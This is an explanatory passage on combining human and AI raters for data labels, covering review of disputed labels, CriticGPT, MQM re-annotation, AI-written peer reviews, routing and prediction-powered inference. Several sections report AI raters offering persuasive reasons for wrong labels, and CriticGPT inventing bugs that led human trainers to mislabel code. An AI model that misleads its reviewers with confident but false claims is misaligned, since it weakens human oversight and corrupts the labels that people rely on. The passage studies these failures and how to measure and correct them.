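The two labels differ on 230 answers. If reviewers judged all of those correctly, 990 of the final labels would be right, compared with 800 of the person's. The person and the AI rater both got the other ten answers wrong, so those never come up for review. To estimate how many such errors remain, the developer can mix a random sample of undisputed answers into the review.

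When no human label exists, developers can use disagreements between AI raters to choose items for review. Google advises them to have two or more models judge each output and look for differences, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

### Persuasive but wrong reasons

An AI rater can give convincing reasons for a wrong label. If reviewers in the example accepted all of its correct reasons but also half of its wrong ones, they would side with it in 210 disputes instead of 190. The final labels would still be 97% right, but the developer would think the AI rater was right in 91% of the disputes, when it was right in only 83%. Reviewers who accepted every reason would reproduce the AI rater's labels, so it would seem never to make a mistake.

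The developer can test for this by having a model argue for some labels that are known to be wrong, and mixing those arguments into the review. If reviewers side with the AI rater in a share S of real disputes, and accept a share t of correct reasons and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of disputes in which the AI rater is right = (S − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (0.913 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 83%. The correction works only if the planted arguments are about as persuasive as the AI rater's real mistakes, which is hard to arrange. Having reviewers write down their own verdict first would also help, as would showing them an argument for each label without revealing which came from the AI rater.

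The reviewers' expertise matters a lot. In 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of them. In the first, a paper claimed that its simulations matched observations of how galaxies had evolved, and Claude objected that the match depended on mixing different calibrations.

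Torrey thought the paper's claim was at worst a little generous, and that Claude's correction relied too heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid. The correction sounds like an expert's, so a reviewer from another field could easily have accepted it. The few cases Torrey examined can't show how many of the 872 claims are wrong.

The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had a better experience using AI to check a few dozen published papers, as reported in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). The AI flagged a mistake in each of five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and all five mistakes were real. Castillo-Ramirez knew the areas the papers covered, and a mathematician can check a supposed gap in a proof by working through it. In the astrophysics case, the reviewer also had to know which calibrations specialists trust.

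### Translators who start from AI annotations

Reviewers can also see an AI rater's work before giving their own ratings. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit existing MQM annotations of errors in translated news articles.

Three translators first marked the errors in each document from scratch. One then edited their own annotations, while the other two edited each other's. Two of the three also edited annotations from an automatic system based on GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old. The researchers didn't tell the translators whose annotations they were editing. The table shows what the translators did with English-to-German translations, as a percentage of the errors already marked.

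| Source of the annotations | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10.2% | 6.4% | 83.4% | 41.0% |
| Another translator | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% |
| An automatic system | 24.9% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 202.1% |

Translators marked many additional errors even when reviewing their own earlier annotations, so much of the benefit seems to come from finding errors they had missed the first time. They added the most marks to the automatic annotations, which started with far fewer.

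Nobody has a definitive list of the errors in a translation, so Riley and colleagues measured annotation quality by how well annotations from separate groups of translators agreed. One measure was the overlap in highlighted text, where 1 means two annotators marked exactly the same characters with the same severity. For English to German, the overlap between two translators working from scratch was 0.324. It rose to 0.394 when one had rechecked their own work and the other had edited a third translator's.

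The researchers then used these rechecked human annotations as a standard and tested whether translators came closer to it when they started from AI annotations. They did in every comparison except one. For English to German, overlap with translators who had rechecked their own work rose from 0.384 to 0.401. The exception was a Chinese-to-English comparison, where overlap stayed at 0.337.

These gains are modest, and translators who agree more closely could still all be making the same mistakes. But extra time can't explain the improvement, because editing the AI annotations took less time than starting from scratch: 2% less for English to German and 12% less for Chinese to English.

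Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators trusted the existing annotations too much. In one document per language pair, they took random words that none of the three translators had marked and labeled them as major errors. They expected translators to keep almost none of them. Translators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German, and one translator kept 78.8%. The false errors were random and unexplained, so a well-argued mistake might have fooled more people. A test like this could help a developer choose reviewers.

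### CriticGPT and invented bugs

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended this work to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that they would know what a good critique should find. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code without help.

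CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors, and raters preferred its critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. The inserted bugs make this stronger evidence than the preferences alone, because the researchers knew the bugs were there whether or not a reviewer could find them. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. The researchers also say some people could surely beat the models.

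The result for bugs that ChatGPT made by itself is less clear. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, but OpenAI's accounts differ on what those critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract says human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says critiques by ChatGPT.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but included more invented ones. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one that scored highest on

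reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A higher λ favors a more thorough critique, at the cost of more false alarms.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and these human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while inventing fewer. Another contractor preferred the teams' critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. But OpenAI says that invented bugs sometimes led its human trainers to label code incorrectly, so CriticGPT caused some human errors as well as preventing others.

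The researchers also used CriticGPT to dispute existing labels. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), it found errors in 24% of the ChatGPT training data that people had marked "flawless", and human reviewers later confirmed the errors. CriticGPT had learned to criticize code, but most of this data wasn't code. The confirmations are weaker evidence if the same reviewers would often have confirmed an invented error.

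### Is a preferred review a more accurate one?

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI-written reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers. The expert reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside researchers to help authors improve a draft before they submit it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

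Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a review of each paper. GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders and chose Claude's in 132 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing who had written the reviews, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. But EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out that the editors hadn't read the papers. They could tell which review was clearer or more thorough, but had little way of knowing whether its criticisms were correct.

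A Chinese article about the study, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 87% of the time but with each other only 80%. This is weak evidence of GPT-5.5's judgment. If GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review every time, the 87% is just how often the editors chose Claude's review (26 of 30 judgments), and Cohen's kappa would be 0. The 30 judgments must also cover fewer than 30 papers, because the editors' agreement with each other could only be calculated if they judged some of the same pairs.

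King and Worthington measured accuracy separately, by checking the reviews' statements about each paper against the paper. A statement counted as wrong only if the paper contradicted it, as when a reviewer complains of missing robustness checks that the paper in fact reports. Errors were found in 152 of the 956 checks on the experts' statements (15.9%) and 57 of the 1,039 checks on Claude's (5.5%).

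A language model did this checking, but Sina reports two tests of its reliability. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. It also caught all 258 false statements the researchers had planted.

Claude's reviews were therefore both preferred and more accurate about what the papers contained, but this doesn't show that the editors preferred them for their accuracy. The audit also covered reviews that Claude wrote without web access, while GPT-5.5's 132 preferences were for reviews it wrote with a special prompt and web searches. And a reviewer can describe a paper accurately but still recommend the wrong statistical test, a mistake this audit wouldn't count.

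The result held up against some obvious objections. Claude's reviews still won every comparison when the researchers considered only pairs of similar length, and when Claude rewrote the human reviews in its own style. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it could read the papers. But Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, passes on a more serious criticism, that the editors probably weren't specialists in the papers' subjects, which can matter a lot, as the astrophysics case shows.

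In a better test, specialists would read each paper before comparing its reviews, and the human review would be more accurate in some pairs. King and Worthington also didn't track whether either kind of review led to better papers. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that their results concern advice to authors, not decisions about what to publish.

### Sending each item to a person or an AI rater

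A developer can use both human and AI raters by routing, which means sending each item to whichever is more reliable for that kind of item. The table gives an invented example.

| Question | Items | People right | AI rater right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | 500 | 80% | 95% |
| Is the explanation clear to beginners? | 300 | 85% | 85% |
| Would local readers find the joke offensive? | 200 | 90% | 70% |

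People would label 835 of the 1,000 items correctly, and the AI rater would label 870 correctly. If people labeled only the 200 jokes and the AI rater labeled the rest, 910 items would be labeled correctly.

It is hard to find out who is reliable. A developer who measures the AI rater's accuracy by its agreement with human labels assumes that people are always right, which leaves cost as the only reason to choose the AI rater. To fill in the table, the developer needs a better standard, such as facts anyone can check, beginners' test results or a survey of local readers. A careful review of the disputed items and a sample of the undisputed ones may also work.

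Small samples limit how finely a developer can sort the items by kind. If reviewers check 50 items of one kind and find that the AI rater was right on about 85%, the standard error is about five percentage points. The developer can act on large differences in accuracy between people and the AI rater, but small ones may be due to chance.

Another approach is to divide the items in several ways, train a reward model on each set of labels and keep the division whose model scores highest on a benchmark. But if the benchmark's labels come from similar human raters, divisions that preserve those raters' mistakes will have an advantage.

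### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Sometimes a developer needs only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would pass. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from a large set of AI labels and a small random sample of human ones:

estimate = average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

The AI rater's pass rate on all the replies is precise but may be biased, and the gap between the human and AI pass rates on a random sample corrects the bias. Suppose an AI rater passes 62% of 10,000 replies. People label a random 200 of them and pass 140 (70%), while the AI rater passes 120 (60%) of the same 200. The human pass rate on the sample is ten points higher, so the estimated share of all 10,000 replies that people would pass is 62% + 10% = 72%.

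The sample must be random. In this example, the person passed 30 replies that the AI rater failed, and the AI rater passed ten that the person failed. If the developer had used only these 40 disputed replies, the correction would have been 50 points instead of ten.

The AI labels add surprisingly little here. With the 200 human labels alone, the estimate would be 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Adding 10,000 AI labels lowers the standard error only to 3.1 points, even though the two raters agree 80% of the time. The developer can do better by giving the AI labels less weight:

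estimate = average human label on the sample + w × (average AI label on all items − average AI label on the sample)

Setting w to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. The best weight here is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 71% and a standard error of 2.7 points. The developer would need about 300 human labels to match that precision without the AI rater.

With the best weight and a very large number of AI labels, n human labels are worth about

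n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 human labels worth about 267, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,050. To double their value, the correlation must be about 0.71.

This puts a limit on the savings when developers test their best models. Suppose the human labels are correct, the tested model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the AI rater also gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. The best the AI rater can do is to catch every wrong answer and reject an equal number of right ones. In general, if both are wrong on a share b, with b below one half, the squared correlation in this best case is

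ρ² = (1 − 2b) / (2(1 − b))

This is always less than one half, so an AI rater that is no more accurate than the model it tests can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels without the AI rater. The savings can be much larger when a strong rater tests a weak model. If the model is right on 60% of questions and the rater is right 95% of the time, with its errors split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, each human label is worth about five.

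The correction moves the estimate toward what the human labels measure, so it helps only if those labels are the right target. GPT-5 judged that the trained model's research plans met 23% of rubric items, while experts judged that they met 80%. Using the experts' labels to correct GPT-5's would bring its figure close to 80%, even if the experts had been too lenient. The method also corrects only the average and leaves each AI label unchanged.

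A developer who doubts the ordinary human labels can use the same formula with more careful labels. If a careful review costs four times as much as a quick rating, the budget for 200 quick ratings pays for 50 reviews. The smaller sample would double the standard error of an estimate based on human labels alone, from 3.2 to 6.5 points. But if the quick raters are ten points too lenient, the 50 reviews will usually give an estimate closer to the truth.
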